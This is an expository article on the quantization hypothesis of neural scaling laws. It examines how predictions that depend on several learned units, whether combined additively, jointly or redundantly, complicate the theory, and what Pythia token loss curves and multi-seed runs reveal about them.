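# Predictions that depend on several learned mechanisms, and the limits of assigning one unit to each token

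## Tokens, loss and the idea that models learn in discrete units

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text piece by piece, and its predictions improve smoothly and fairly predictably as it is made larger and trained on more text. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the quantization hypothesis to explain this. On this account, a model acquires knowledge and skills in discrete units, each learned completely or not at all, and the improvement looks smooth because it averages over many small jumps. The simplest version of the theory ties each prediction to one unit. Most predictions in real text seem to depend on several, which challenges both the theory's mathematics and the methods used to look for the units.

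### Predicting the next symbol

A language model processes text as a string of symbols, mostly words and fragments of words. Given the symbols so far, it assigns a probability to every symbol that might come next. For the opening "So long and thanks for", an example model in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Engineers often call the symbols tokens, but here a token is one position in one document, together with the context before it, where the model must predict the next symbol. The "all" after "So long and thanks for" is therefore a different token from an "all" in another sentence.

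The cross-entropy loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the symbol that came next in the training text. Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits. In the example, the loss is 1.18 bits, or 0.82 nats, if "all" comes next, and 3.64 bits if "that" does. The loss is zero if the model gave the correct symbol a probability of 1, and exactly one bit if that probability was one half. The mean loss is the average loss over all tokens.

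A model's predictions depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Training repeatedly computes the gradient for a batch of tokens and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the batch's mean loss. Each token also has its own gradient. If two tokens have similar gradients, similar changes to the same weights would lower the loss on both. Michaud and colleagues use that similarity to sort tokens into groups that supposedly share a unit.

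### Smooth averages and abrupt abilities

Researchers have found that the mean loss falls as a power law in the size of the model and in the amount of training text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, give the usual form:

$$L(N, D) = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of symbols in training, $E$ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Each doubling of $N$ shrinks the second term by the same small percentage, and each doubling of $D$ does likewise for the third. On Pythia, a family of openly available models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for model size, which means that ten times as many weights reduce the loss by only about 17 per cent. They fitted that exponent to the six smallest models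 because the largest of the seven deviated from the line.

The additive form describes measurements, and it implies that the penalty for having less text is the same for small and large models. But Xu and colleagues found that the penalty grew with model size when they trained models for many passes over the same limited text.

Particular abilities can appear abruptly as models grow, even though the mean loss falls smoothly. A small model and a somewhat larger one may both fail at a task that an even larger one can do. How real this abruptness is remains disputed, and Michaud (2023), in a talk about the paper, called the observation slightly controversial. If it is real in at least some cases, a theory of scaling has to explain how abilities that appear abruptly can produce a smooth mean loss.

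### The three parts of the hypothesis

Michaud and colleagues' answer has three parts. The first is that predicting text breaks down into discrete pieces of knowledge and skills, which they call quanta, after Max Planck's quanta of energy. (The name is unrelated to quantization, the practice of storing weights at low precision.) A unit might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm. For example, a model has to do arithmetic to continue the text "2534 + 7261 =", because it could not memorise every sum. A model either has a given unit or lacks it, and its performance depends only on which units it has.

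Second, the units have a natural order. Some lower the mean loss more than others, and a well-trained model should learn the most useful ones first. Scaling up then means learning more units in this fixed order. This is a strong simplification, since it reduces the whole state of a model to one number $n$, the count of units learned.

The third part concerns use frequency, the share of all tokens on which a unit affects the loss. Michaud and colleagues suppose that use frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies in a language roughly do, so a few units affect the loss very often while a very long tail of others rarely do.

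The power law in the loss comes from this third part, but it has rival explanations. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports scaling laws in models trained on random walks over graphs, even though the correlations in that data follow no power law. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict how loss falls with data from two measurable properties of text, without invoking discrete units. A power law in the loss is therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis by itself.

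### Deriving the scaling law when each token needs one unit

Number the units from the most used to the least used, and let $p_k$ be the use frequency of unit $k$. The third part of the hypothesis becomes

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}, \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the sum $1 + 2^{-(\alpha+1)} + 3^{-(\alpha+1)} + \dots$ and serves only to make the frequencies add up to 1. Suppose also that a token has an average loss of $b$ while the model lacks the unit it needs, and a lower average loss of $a$ afterwards, with the same $a$ and $b$ for every unit.

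Now take a model that has learned the first $n$ units. Its mean loss is

$$L_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} a\,p_k + \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} b\,p_k .$$

**The one-unit assumption enters at this line.** If every token depends on one unit, the tokens fall into separate piles, one for each unit. Pile $k$ holds a share $p_k$ of all tokens, and its average loss depends only on unit $k$, so the mean loss is a sum over piles. Michaud and colleagues call such tokens monogenic, after the genetics term for traits that depend on a single gene; "single-unit" is plainer. If some tokens need two units, they belong in two piles and the shares add up to more than 1. The loss on such a token also depends on which of its two units the model has, so $a$ and $b$ no longer cover the cases. A token that needs no unit causes less trouble, because its loss is the same at every $n$ and changes only the constants.

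The rest is arithmetic. Because the $p_k$ add up to 1, the sum simplifies to

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k ,$$

which is the floor $a$ plus the extra loss $b-a$ on the share of tokens whose unit is still missing. To estimate that share, replace the sum by an integral:

$$\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

The approximation is a good one for large $n$. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, give exact bounds: the sum lies between $(n+1)^{-\alpha}/\alpha$ and $n^{-\alpha}/\alpha$, and these two close in on each other as $n$ grows. Putting the pieces together,

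$$L_n \approx a + C n^{-\alpha}, \qquad C = \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)} .$$

For example, suppose $\alpha = 1$, so that a unit's frequency of use is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, and suppose the loss on a token is 5 bits before the model learns its unit and 1 bit after. Since $\zeta(2)$ is about 1.645, 60.8 per cent of tokens depend on the first unit and 15.2 per cent on the second. A model with only these two units lacks the unit for the remaining 24.0 per cent, so its mean loss is $0.760 \times 1 + 0.240 \times 5 = 1.96$ bits.

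| Units learned | Tokens whose unit is missing | Exact mean loss (bits) | Loss from $a + Cn^{-\alpha}$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2% | 2.57 | 3.43 |
| 2 | 24.0% | 1.96 | 2.22 |
| 10 | 5.8% | 1.231 | 1.243 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1.0242 | 1.0243 |

Each time the model learns a unit, the loss on the tokens that need it drops at once from 5 bits to 1. But so few tokens need the hundredth unit that learning it lowers the mean loss by only about 0.00024 bits, and the curve looks smooth on any ordinary plot.

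Loss would fall much more slowly on real language than in this example. With the Pythia exponent of 0.083 instead of 1, the most used unit would serve about 8 per cent of tokens, and a model would need roughly 4,200 times as many units to halve its distance from the loss floor.

The result does not require $a$ and $b$ to be the same for every unit. Michaud and colleagues also try a version in which tokens that rely on rarer units have a higher loss before the model learns those units, with $b_k = -\log p_k$ and $a_k = 0$. The loss then includes an extra term in $n^{-\alpha}\log n$, so it follows a power law only approximately.

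So far the law relates loss to the number of units, which nobody can count directly, so relating loss to model size and data requires further assumptions. If each unit takes up the same number of weights, $n$ is proportional to $N$, and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. For data, suppose that a model must be trained on $\tau$ examples that use a unit before it learns that unit. A training set of $D$ examples contains about $D p_k$ that use unit $k$, so the last unit learned is the one for which $D p_n = \tau$. Solving for $n$ gives $n \propto D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and the loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. A similar argument gives the same exponent for the number of training steps, if the time to learn a unit is inversely proportional to how often it is used. The theory thus predicts a fixed relation between the exponents for size and data. Michaud and colleagues compared this prediction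 with exponents from earlier studies and judged the figures too messy to settle the matter.

### A task with one unit per input

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to satisfy its assumptions. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are on, and 0 otherwise. In a sparse parity problem, the network receives a long string of bits and must output the parity of a few of them, without being given their positions. Multitask sparse parity combines many such problems. The main experiment has 500 subtasks and 100 task bits, and the answer to each subtask is the parity of its own fixed set of three task bits. Each input begins with 500 control bits, followed by the task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it indicates the subtask.

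Every input therefore belongs to one subtask and needs one computation, so the inputs divide cleanly by subtask, as the derivation assumes, by construction. Subtask frequencies follow a power law with $\alpha = 0.4$, so the most common subtask accounts for about a third of all inputs and the rarest for roughly one in 17,000. Until the network finds the right three bits for a subtask, it can do no better than random guessing, which gives a loss of 1 bit. Once it finds them, it can bring the loss close to zero. The mean loss in bits is therefore close to the share of inputs whose subtask the network has yet to learn.

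Michaud and colleagues trained small networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons on this task. The loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau until it dropped, which mostly happened first for common subtasks and later or not at all for rare ones. The mean loss over all subtasks fell roughly as a power law in network size, training examples and training steps. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes the same sharp transition for each parity in the same task.

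Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 two-bit parity tasks, with frequencies inversely proportional to rank. The fall in the weighted mean loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall in loss on the median task. The network tended to learn more frequent tasks earlier, though not strictly in order of frequency (the rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80).

Even in this favorable setting, the measured exponents differ somewhat from the predicted ones. With $\alpha = 0.4$ the theory predicts an exponent of about 0.29 for training steps, but Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.45. They attribute the gap to the rarer subtasks, which the network learned faster than it would have if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. The exponents for size and data also drifted from the predictions as they varied $\alpha$. For data, they suspect this happened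 because their procedure stopped training before the network had learned every subtask it could; the number of subtasks it eventually learned did grow with data roughly as predicted.

These experiments show that jumps on single-unit inputs can add up to a smooth power law, but they cannot show that language works this way, because real text is not constructed with one control bit on at a time. Michaud said in the talk that it was "kind of complicated" whether this account describes language modelling. The one-unit form is still used, however. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) assigns each token exactly one task to argue that a more expressive type of model should scale better. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects more broadly that the hypothesis usually treats skills as independent contributions and leaves the dependencies between them unexplored.

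Michaud and colleagues themselves doubted the assumption. Across the Pythia models, they typically saw the loss on an individual token improve at several model sizes rather than in a single drop. They took this as a sign that most tokens are multi-unit, meaning that their loss depends on more than one unit. If that is right, the derivation's assumption that each token belongs to one unit is false for most of the text that language models learn from. Does a scaling law still follow from discrete units without that assumption?

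## One unit, several units, and the ways several units can combine

The answer depends partly on how the units behind a prediction combine. Two units might each lower the loss by their own amount, lower it only when the model has both, or be redundant, so that having both helps no more than having one. Each case should produce a different loss curve for a single token, though some of the curves are easy to confuse.

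### Loss as a function of the units learned

Let $S$ be the set of units that a model has learned, and let $\ell(S)$ be its loss on one token. The token depends on a unit if adding that unit to at least one possible set changes the loss. A single-unit token depends on exactly one unit, and a multi-unit token depends on more than one. One set is enough because a unit may have no effect on the loss in a small model but a large effect in a model that has also learned some other unit.

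For two units, A and B, four numbers describe the token completely: the loss with neither unit, $\ell(\varnothing)$, with one of them, $\ell(A)$ or $\ell(B)$, and with both, $\ell(AB)$. The interaction term is the drop from both units minus the two separate drops:

$$I = [\ell(\varnothing)-\ell(AB)] - [\ell(\varnothing)-\ell(A)] - [\ell(\varnothing)-\ell(B)]$$

If $I$ is zero, the dependence is additive, and each unit lowers the loss by the same amount whether or not the other is present. If $I$ is positive, the dependence is joint, and the two units together lower the loss by more than the sum of their separate reductions. If $I$ is negative, the dependence is redundant, and the units overlap, so each lowers the loss by less when the other is present.

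Rearranging the terms gives a more intuitive reading:

$$I = [\ell(A)-\ell(AB)] - [\ell(\varnothing)-\ell(B)]$$

This is how much more B lowers the loss in a model that already has A than in a model that has neither.

With three or more units, checking pairs is not enough. Suppose the correct symbol is the parity of three random bits and each unit supplies one bit. A model with just two of the bits can only guess, so every pair has zero interaction when the third unit is absent, yet all three units together remove the whole loss. The natural extension is to compare the drop in loss from a group of units with the sum of the drops from each unit alone. The dependence is fully additive only if the two agree for every group.

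### Two units in four worked cases

Suppose the text calls for a French capital and the candidates are Paris, Lyon, Rome and Leeds. A language model gives each candidate a raw score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With neither unit, all four logits are 0, Paris has a probability of one quarter, and the loss is $\ln 4 = 1.386$ nats. A "French city" unit adds 3 to the logits of Paris and Lyon, and a "capital" unit adds 3 to those of Paris and Rome. Either unit alone gives Paris a probability of

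$$\frac{e^3}{2e^3+2} = 0.476,$$

for a loss of 0.742 nats. With both, the logits are 6, 3, 3 and 0, so Paris has a probability of

$$\frac{e^6}{e^6+2e^3+1} = 0.907,$$

and the loss is 0.097 nats. Each unit takes 0.645 nats off the loss whether it comes first or second, so the dependence is additive.

The sum is exact because the last denominator equals $(e^3+1)^2$. The probability of Paris is then the product of two separate probabilities, one for the country and one for being a capital, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. If Leeds is removed from the list, the same two units with the same logits give losses of 1.099, 0.718 and 0.095 nats, and the interaction rises from zero to 0.242. Exact additivity is therefore probably rare in real text, and it is usually more useful to ask whether the interaction is small compared with the separate drops.

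In a redundant case with only two candidates, each unit adds 3 to the correct candidate's logit. One unit might recall a name from a stock phrase while the other copies it from earlier in the document. The loss falls from 0.693 nats with neither unit to 0.049 with one and 0.002 with both. The logit rises in equal steps, from 0 to 3 to 6, but the first step leaves almost no loss for the second to remove.

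The clearest joint case is exclusive or (XOR), the parity of two bits. The correct symbol is 1 if exactly one of two random bits is on, and each unit supplies one of the bits. A model with only one of them predicts no better than a model with neither, so the loss is 1 bit with no units, 1 bit with either unit alone, and 0 with both.

A milder joint case uses NAND, a rule whose answer is 0 if both bits are on and 1 otherwise. The answer is 1 three quarters of the time, so a model with neither unit does best by giving 1 a probability of 0.75, for an average loss of 0.811 bits. A model with one unit can predict the answer with certainty when that unit's bit is off, which is half the time. When the bit is on, 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the average loss over both cases is 0.5 bits. With both units the loss is zero.

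| Case | Loss with neither | With one | With both | First drop | Second drop | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (French capital) | 1.386 nats | 0.742 | 0.097 | 0.645 | 0.645 | 0 |
| Joint (XOR) | 1 bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Partly joint (NAND) | 0.811 bits | 0.5 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.5 | +0.189 |
| Redundant (same candidate) | 0.693 nats | 0.049 | 0.002 | 0.645 | 0.046 | −0.598 |

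In all four cases the two units are interchangeable, so the interaction is simply the second drop minus the first, apart from rounding.

### The loss curves these cases predict

Suppose that a model learns A early in training and B much later. On the French-capital token, the loss falls in two equal steps with a plateau between them. On the NAND task, it falls in a smaller step and then a larger one. On the XOR token, the loss doesn't change when the model learns A, then drops sharply when it learns B. On the redundant token, the loss drops sharply when the model learns A, and the later drop is so small that ordinary noise would hide it.

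The XOR and redundant curves each have one visible drop, like the curve of a single-unit token, so counting drops can undercount units. Two units learned at nearly the same time also produce what looks like one drop, however they interact. Similarly, Michaud and colleagues point out that performance on a whole task can jump because the task needs one unit, or because it needs several that are close together in the learning order.

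A curve with two clear drops also doesn't show how the units combine. If the model always learns A before B, no point on the curve gives the loss with B alone, which is one of the four numbers in the interaction term. For example, if a token's loss falls from 2 bits to 1 when the model learns A and then to 0 when it learns B, the same curve fits three kinds of dependence. The dependence is additive if B alone would have lowered the loss to 1 bit, joint if B alone would have left it at 2, and redundant if B alone would have lowered it to 0.

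Researchers can get closer to the missing number by disabling parts of a trained model. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways in which several components can feed into one, which they call AND, OR and ADDER gates. They sorted the connections inside GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, into these types, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Then they removed one or two connections from a gate and measured how far the output shifted. Removing one connection from an AND gate shifted the output about as much as removing two. Removing one from an OR gate had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one.

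These are the same patterns of joint, redundant and additive dependence, except that the experiment starts with everything in place and removes parts. Chen and colleagues show that disrupting one component of a working run at least partly misses OR gates, because the backup keeps the output intact, while restoring one component of a disrupted run misses AND gates. The results in the table above also depend on the starting point. Removing one unit from a model with both XOR units loses a full bit, but adding one to a model with neither gains nothing. The parallel is only logical, however, because the gates join components inside a finished network, which need not have learned those components separately.

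### One rule, different kinds of dependence

The NAND figures in the table are averages over many inputs, but a token is a single position with a fixed context. For single inputs, NAND can produce any of the three kinds of dependence, and the input determines which.

- If both bits are on, the answer is 0, which a model with neither unit thinks only 25 per cent likely. Its loss is 2 bits, and each unit takes off one bit. The dependence is additive.
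- If both bits are off, the loss starts at 0.415 bits, and either unit alone removes all of it. The dependence is redundant, with an interaction of −0.415.
- If one bit is on and the other off, the unit that supplies the "off" bit removes the whole loss. The unit that supplies the "on" bit, acting alone, raises it from 0.415 to 1 bit, because the model loses its good reason to favor 1. The interaction is +0.585.

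The mixed inputs make up half of the total and the other two types a quarter each, so the average interaction is 0.189, as in the table. An average over a task can therefore hide what happens on individual tokens. The mixed case also shows that a unit can lower the mean loss while raising the loss on particular tokens, so a rise in a token's loss curve does not necessarily mean that the model has forgotten something.

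The kind of dependence also varies with the scale of measurement. In the French-capital example, each unit multiplies the probability of Paris by about 1.9, so the effects are additive in log-probability. In probability, the first unit adds 0.226 and the second adds 0.431, so the same token looks joint. The redundant token looks additive in logits. Geneticists have the same difficulty with traits. *Learning epistatic polygenic phenotypes with Boolean interactions* notes that effects which multiply become additive on a logarithmic scale, and *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* shows that any non-linear change of scale creates interactions in an additive trait, given enough data to detect them. Some interactions remain under every change of scale. XOR is one of them, because a unit that has no effect alone on one scale has none on any other. For scaling laws the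 right scale is the loss, because the mean loss averages losses, not probabilities or logits.

### A staircase in hierarchical sparse parity

Minniti and colleagues tested whether a network's loss plateaus at the predicted levels. They extended the multitask parity problem to hierarchical sparse parity, in which some answers combine several parities. They used NAND rather than XOR to combine them, because the XOR of two parities is a longer parity, which would collapse the layers into one. The network receives only the bit string and an arbitrary task label, so it has to learn which bits are relevant and how to combine them.

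The 64 separate parity tasks served as the single-unit comparison, and the loss on each fell in one sharp transition. In reruns with new starting weights, or with the frequencies reassigned among the tasks, the model learned 62 to 64 of the parities, and it again tended to learn the more frequent tasks earlier (rank correlations from −0.63 to −0.77).

They then trained a network with two hidden layers on 32 composed tasks. Each task's answer is the NAND of a private input bit, which no other task uses, and a three-bit parity shared with seven other tasks. That makes 36 candidate units: 32 private bits and four shared parities. If the network learns a task's two components at different times, that task's loss should start at 0.811 bits, pause at 0.5 and then fall to zero.

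One task that Minniti and colleagues single out behaved this way. They count a bit or parity as acquired when it reaches 80 per cent of its full effect on the output. The private bit passed this threshold at step 750, and the loss then stayed close to half a bit for thousands of steps before it fell sharply. The shared parity passed the threshold at step 12,550, even though eight tasks rely on it. It presumably took longer because the network had to find three bits together instead of one.

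The timing does not match the theory exactly. The network already answered every test input for this task correctly at step 11,400, more than a thousand steps before the shared parity counted as learned. So the step at which a network "has" a unit depends on the test used. The network also lost some of what it had learned, solving all 32 tasks perfectly at its best checkpoint but only 28 at the end of training, although the mean loss was by then under 0.003 bits.

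Minniti and colleagues describe a single run on one task in detail, and they are careful about what it can establish. Any model that makes the best use of the private bit and ignores the shared parity will have a loss of half a bit, however it works inside. The plateau therefore supports the calculation of the loss expected from partial knowledge, but it does not prove that the network computes two parts and then combines them.

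### The terms from genetics

Single-unit tokens were originally called "monogenic", after traits that depend on one gene, such as cystic fibrosis, the example Michaud and colleagues give. They call multi-unit tokens "polygenic", after traits that depend on many genes. They treat polygenicity as a matter of degree, since some predictions presumably use a few units and others use many.

Their definition of "polygenic" does not specify how the units combine, but they explain gradual curves by saying that the units help "additively", with each improving the prediction a little. This claim is stronger than the evidence requires, because the NAND task also improves twice although its dependence on the units is partly joint. People sometimes also use "polygenic" to mean that the loss drops only once several units are all in place. That is the extreme joint case, and it would produce an abrupt curve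 rather than the gradual one expected from many units helping additively.

Geneticists use the word epistasis for genes whose effects do not simply add. The classic example comes from William Bateson and Reginald Punnett, who crossed white-flowered peas and got purple offspring. When they crossed the purple plants with each other, the next generation had purple and white flowers in a ratio of 9 to 7. *Clinical Implications of Digenic Inheritance and Epistasis in Primary Immunodeficiency Disorders* explains that the purple pigment needs two enzymes, and a plant that lacks a working gene for even one of them has white flowers. In the second generation, three quarters of plants have at least one working copy of a given gene, so $\tfrac34 \times \tfrac34 = \tfrac{9}{16}$ have both. This is joint dependence of the XOR sort, where one component alone has no effect. Geneticists find such cases hard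 to detect, and *Epistasis* reports that many regard an interaction with no separate effects as "the most diabolical form."

*Survival of the Curviest* measures epistasis in an individual by comparing it with a reference genotype and calculating what share of the difference the separate effects of two genes account for. The same ratio works for tokens if the reference is a model with neither unit. The separate drops add up to 100 per cent of the combined drop in the French-capital case, 77 per cent for NAND, 0 per cent for XOR, and 187 per cent in the redundant case, where the sum counts the units' shared effect twice.

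The analogy is imperfect. A breeder can produce plants that have either gene without the other, and so can observe all four combinations, but a model that learns its units in a fixed order passes through only three.

The analogy with genetics also breaks down for typical cases. *Plant biochemical genetics in the multiomics era* reports that most of the genetic variance researchers observe in traits measured by degree, such as height, is additive, though epistasis still matters at many places in the genome. This finding describes differences among members of a population and depends on how common each gene variant is, so it gives no reason to expect the units behind a typical token to add up.

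### Steps, shared neurons and learning order

A single unit may involve several steps in successive layers of the network. If the model acquires all of those steps together, they form one unit, and a token that relies on them is a single-unit token. Minniti and colleagues define a function as basic only if the model acquires it as one coordinated change. Steps count as separate units if the model can have one without the other. The two enzymes of the pea flower, for example, are successive steps of one process, but they are two components in this sense because a plant can inherit one without the other.

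The sharing of neurons or weights concerns how the network stores its units, whereas a token is multi-unit because of what its loss depends on. One neuron may respond in several unrelated contexts and contribute to a different unit in each. Minniti and colleagues note that their description does not require each unit to have its own weights, provided that researchers can still track each unit's contribution. A token could therefore rely on a single unit even if a hundred other units use the same weights. One unit can also serve many tokens, as each shared parity does for eight tasks, without making any of those tokens multi-unit.

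Learning order causes the most trouble, because the model often learns units that work together one after another. Minniti and colleagues give the example of a network that has to compute $x^8$. Learning this directly may be hard, but a network that can already square numbers only has to apply squaring three times. In their account, the time to learn a unit is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network can already do, divided by how frequently it is used. An earlier unit can therefore shorten the time it takes to learn a later one, whereas the interaction term compares losses after the units have been learned. Suppose that learning unit A helps the network learn unit B. A token that uses B is still single-unit if the network could discard A once it had learned B, but it depends on both units if B uses A every time it runs. Disabling A after training would distinguish these cases.

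Another experiment by Minniti and colleagues shows that a network can learn a task before it learns another task that the first is built from. They trained networks on parent tasks, each a plain parity, and on child tasks, each the NAND of a parent's answer and another parity. When child tasks came up 1.1 times as often as their parents, the network learned the parent first in all 96 comparisons across three runs. When child tasks came up five times as often, the network learned the child first in 73 of the 96.

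In those child-first runs, treating each child task as its own unit also predicted the loss better than treating it as a combination that includes the parent, with a median error of 0.070 bits against 0.136. The correct answers to the child tasks were the same throughout, but whether one unit or several described the tasks best depended on how often their parts had appeared in training.

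## What the loss curves of single tokens show about how common multi-unit predictions are

In the parity experiments, the designers know which bits each answer needs. Nobody knows which units each token needs in real text, so researchers have to infer the number of units from the token's loss curve. The claim that most tokens are multi-unit rests mainly on the loss curves that Michaud and colleagues drew for the Pythia models.

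### The Pythia curves

Michaud and colleagues ran seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens from the test portion of the Pile, a large collection of English text. The models range from 19 million to 6.4 billion weights, not counting embedding weights, which convert between symbols and the network's internal numbers. Each token has a loss curve of seven points, one for each model.

On some tokens, the loss drops at one model size and changes little at others, but more typically it improves at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues' conclusion that predicting most tokens involves several units depends on the assumption that larger models have the same units as smaller ones, plus more.

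They reached this conclusion by looking through many curves. They did not publish a count or define how steep a fall must be to qualify as a drop. They chose the printed curves as extreme examples to contrast abrupt and gradual improvement, so readers cannot estimate the proportions from those either.

In the parity task, the loss on a subtask is close to 1 bit before the network learns it and close to zero afterwards, so the distribution of losses has two peaks. The distribution of the Pythia models' losses on individual tokens has no second peak. Losses near zero are by far the most common, and larger models have more of them, but the rest are spread over a wide range.

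The lack of a clear second peak is weak evidence against single-unit tokens, because tokens in real text have different losses before and after learning. A rare surname might start at 15 bits and fall to 2, while a comma might start at 3 and fall to 0.5. The combined distribution of many such tokens would have no clear second peak even if every token depended on exactly one unit.

Many tokens have almost no loss, but they contribute little to the mean loss, most of which comes from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits. A scaling law depends on the share of the loss that falls on multi-unit tokens, which could therefore differ a good deal from the share of tokens that are multi-unit. Michaud and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that tokens with very low loss are more likely to be single-unit. If so, counting tokens would understate the problem for the theory.

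### How many units seven points can reveal

Seven models leave six gaps between neighbouring sizes. Suppose that a token depends additively on two units, and that the models are equally likely to acquire each unit in any of the six gaps, independently of the other. There are 36 combinations:

- In 6 of them (17 per cent), both units arrive in the same gap and the curve has one drop.
- In 10 (28 per cent), they arrive in neighbouring gaps, and the loss slides down over three successive sizes with no plateau.
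- In 20 (56 per cent), the curve has two drops with a flat stretch between them.

So even in this simple case, one in six tokens that depend on two units would look like a single-unit token. The loss curve of a token that depends on twenty units would have at most six drops.

The gaps between model sizes are also wide. If the number of units is proportional to the number of weights, as the derivation of the scaling law assumes, the largest Pythia model has about 340 times as many units as the smallest. On average, each model has 2.6 times as many units as the next smaller one, so more than 60 per cent of its units are new. Two units can therefore be far apart in the learning order and still first appear in the same model.

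Testing more model sizes would narrow the gaps between them, but it would not reveal every unit. As the XOR and redundant cases showed, a token can depend on two units and still have only one visible drop in its loss curve, however many sizes are tested.

These limits all lead to undercounting, but random variation can cause errors in both directions. Each point on a Pythia curve comes from one model trained once, and another model of the same size might have done better or worse on that token. Bad luck at one size can make a gradual decline look like a sharp drop, or make a single drop look like two. Searching for the clearest examples makes this worse. Even if chance produces a clean-looking drop on only one token in 10,000, a set of 10 million tokens will contain about a thousand such drops.

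Michaud and colleagues recognized that noise might explain some of their sharp drops. They proposed training several models at each size, each with a different random seed. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. If the mean loss across seeds fell smoothly with size, the sharp drop in the original curve would have been due to noise.

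### What other seeds do on the same tokens

Michaud later tried a small version of this test, described in the essay *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis* (January 2026). Michaud took tokens whose loss dropped between the 160M and 410M Pythia models (sizes that include embedding weights), then checked the loss on those tokens in 160M models trained from other seeds. Often these models had made partial progress, with a loss between the two original values, but on some tokens they had made none.

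The partial progress on these tokens is evidence against each one depending on a single unit. If a token depended on one unit that a model either has or lacks, every run should have either the high loss or the low one. Intermediate losses would appear if some runs had learned only one of two units, as with the French-capital token, where either unit alone brings half of the total improvement. They would also appear if models learned the relevant skill gradually, in which case there would be no discrete units to count.

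Part of this result comes from how the tokens were chosen. Selecting tokens on which the original 160M model did badly and the 410M model did well favors tokens on which the 160M model was unlucky, so other seeds should do better on average, whatever the mechanism. Luck is a less likely explanation for the tokens on which the other seeds also made no progress, so these are the best candidates for a real jump between the two sizes. But such a jump could still come from several units that work only together.

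Comparisons like this have become easier since van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released nine more training runs at each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million weights, for a total of ten per size. Average accuracy on standard tests was mostly stable across seeds, but individual answers varied much more. On two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A token loss curve measures a single item, and a stable average can hide a good deal of variation at that level.

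The variation between seeds depends on the token and the model size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of five PolyPythias seeds at each size on 4,662 tokens. The runs agreed best on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of". On infrequent tokens, their predictions differed more at the end of training than at the start, when every run gave all symbols nearly the same probability. Late in training, the predictions of larger models converged across seeds, while those of the smallest barely did. Noise is therefore worst for the smallest models on a scaling curve and for rare tokens, which are also the tokens most likely to need rarely used units.

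Fehlauer and colleagues' figure for the largest size is probably inflated because their five seeds include seed 3. Van der Wal and colleagues identified seeds 3 and 4, two of the ten 410M runs, as outliers whose loss spiked during training. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports that the final predictions of these two runs are much further from those of the other runs, and leaves them out of its average. Anyone who compares token losses across the 410M runs should check whether the result depends on these two.

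### Why the average over seeds is not enough

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) show in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that ten runs per size are still too few for some purposes. They trained small networks on addition, using 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on longer sums than any in training. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of runs that had learned to handle longer sums and one of runs that had not. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. On a counting task with 250 seeds, the scaling curve jumped suddenly for one choice of seed and was nearly straight for another.

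The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of scoring answers as right or wrong, so they were not just a product of that scoring. They also appeared in a real language model, the small open model Qwen2.5-0.5B. The researchers reset its last attention layer and output layer in 80 random ways, and trained each version further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10 per cent of the mix, the distribution of loss on such questions across the 80 runs had more than one peak (p < 0.001).

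These findings expose a flaw in the test that Michaud and colleagues first proposed. For example, a single-unit token might have a loss of 5 bits without its unit and 1 bit with it. If 10, 40, 70 and 100 per cent of runs learn the unit at four successive sizes, the mean loss across seeds is 4.6, 3.4, 2.2 and 1.0 bits. The mean falls evenly, even though each run has a loss of either 5 bits or 1 bit. Because an all-or-nothing unit can produce a smooth mean, researchers have to look at the distribution of losses across runs to find out whether the unit is discrete.

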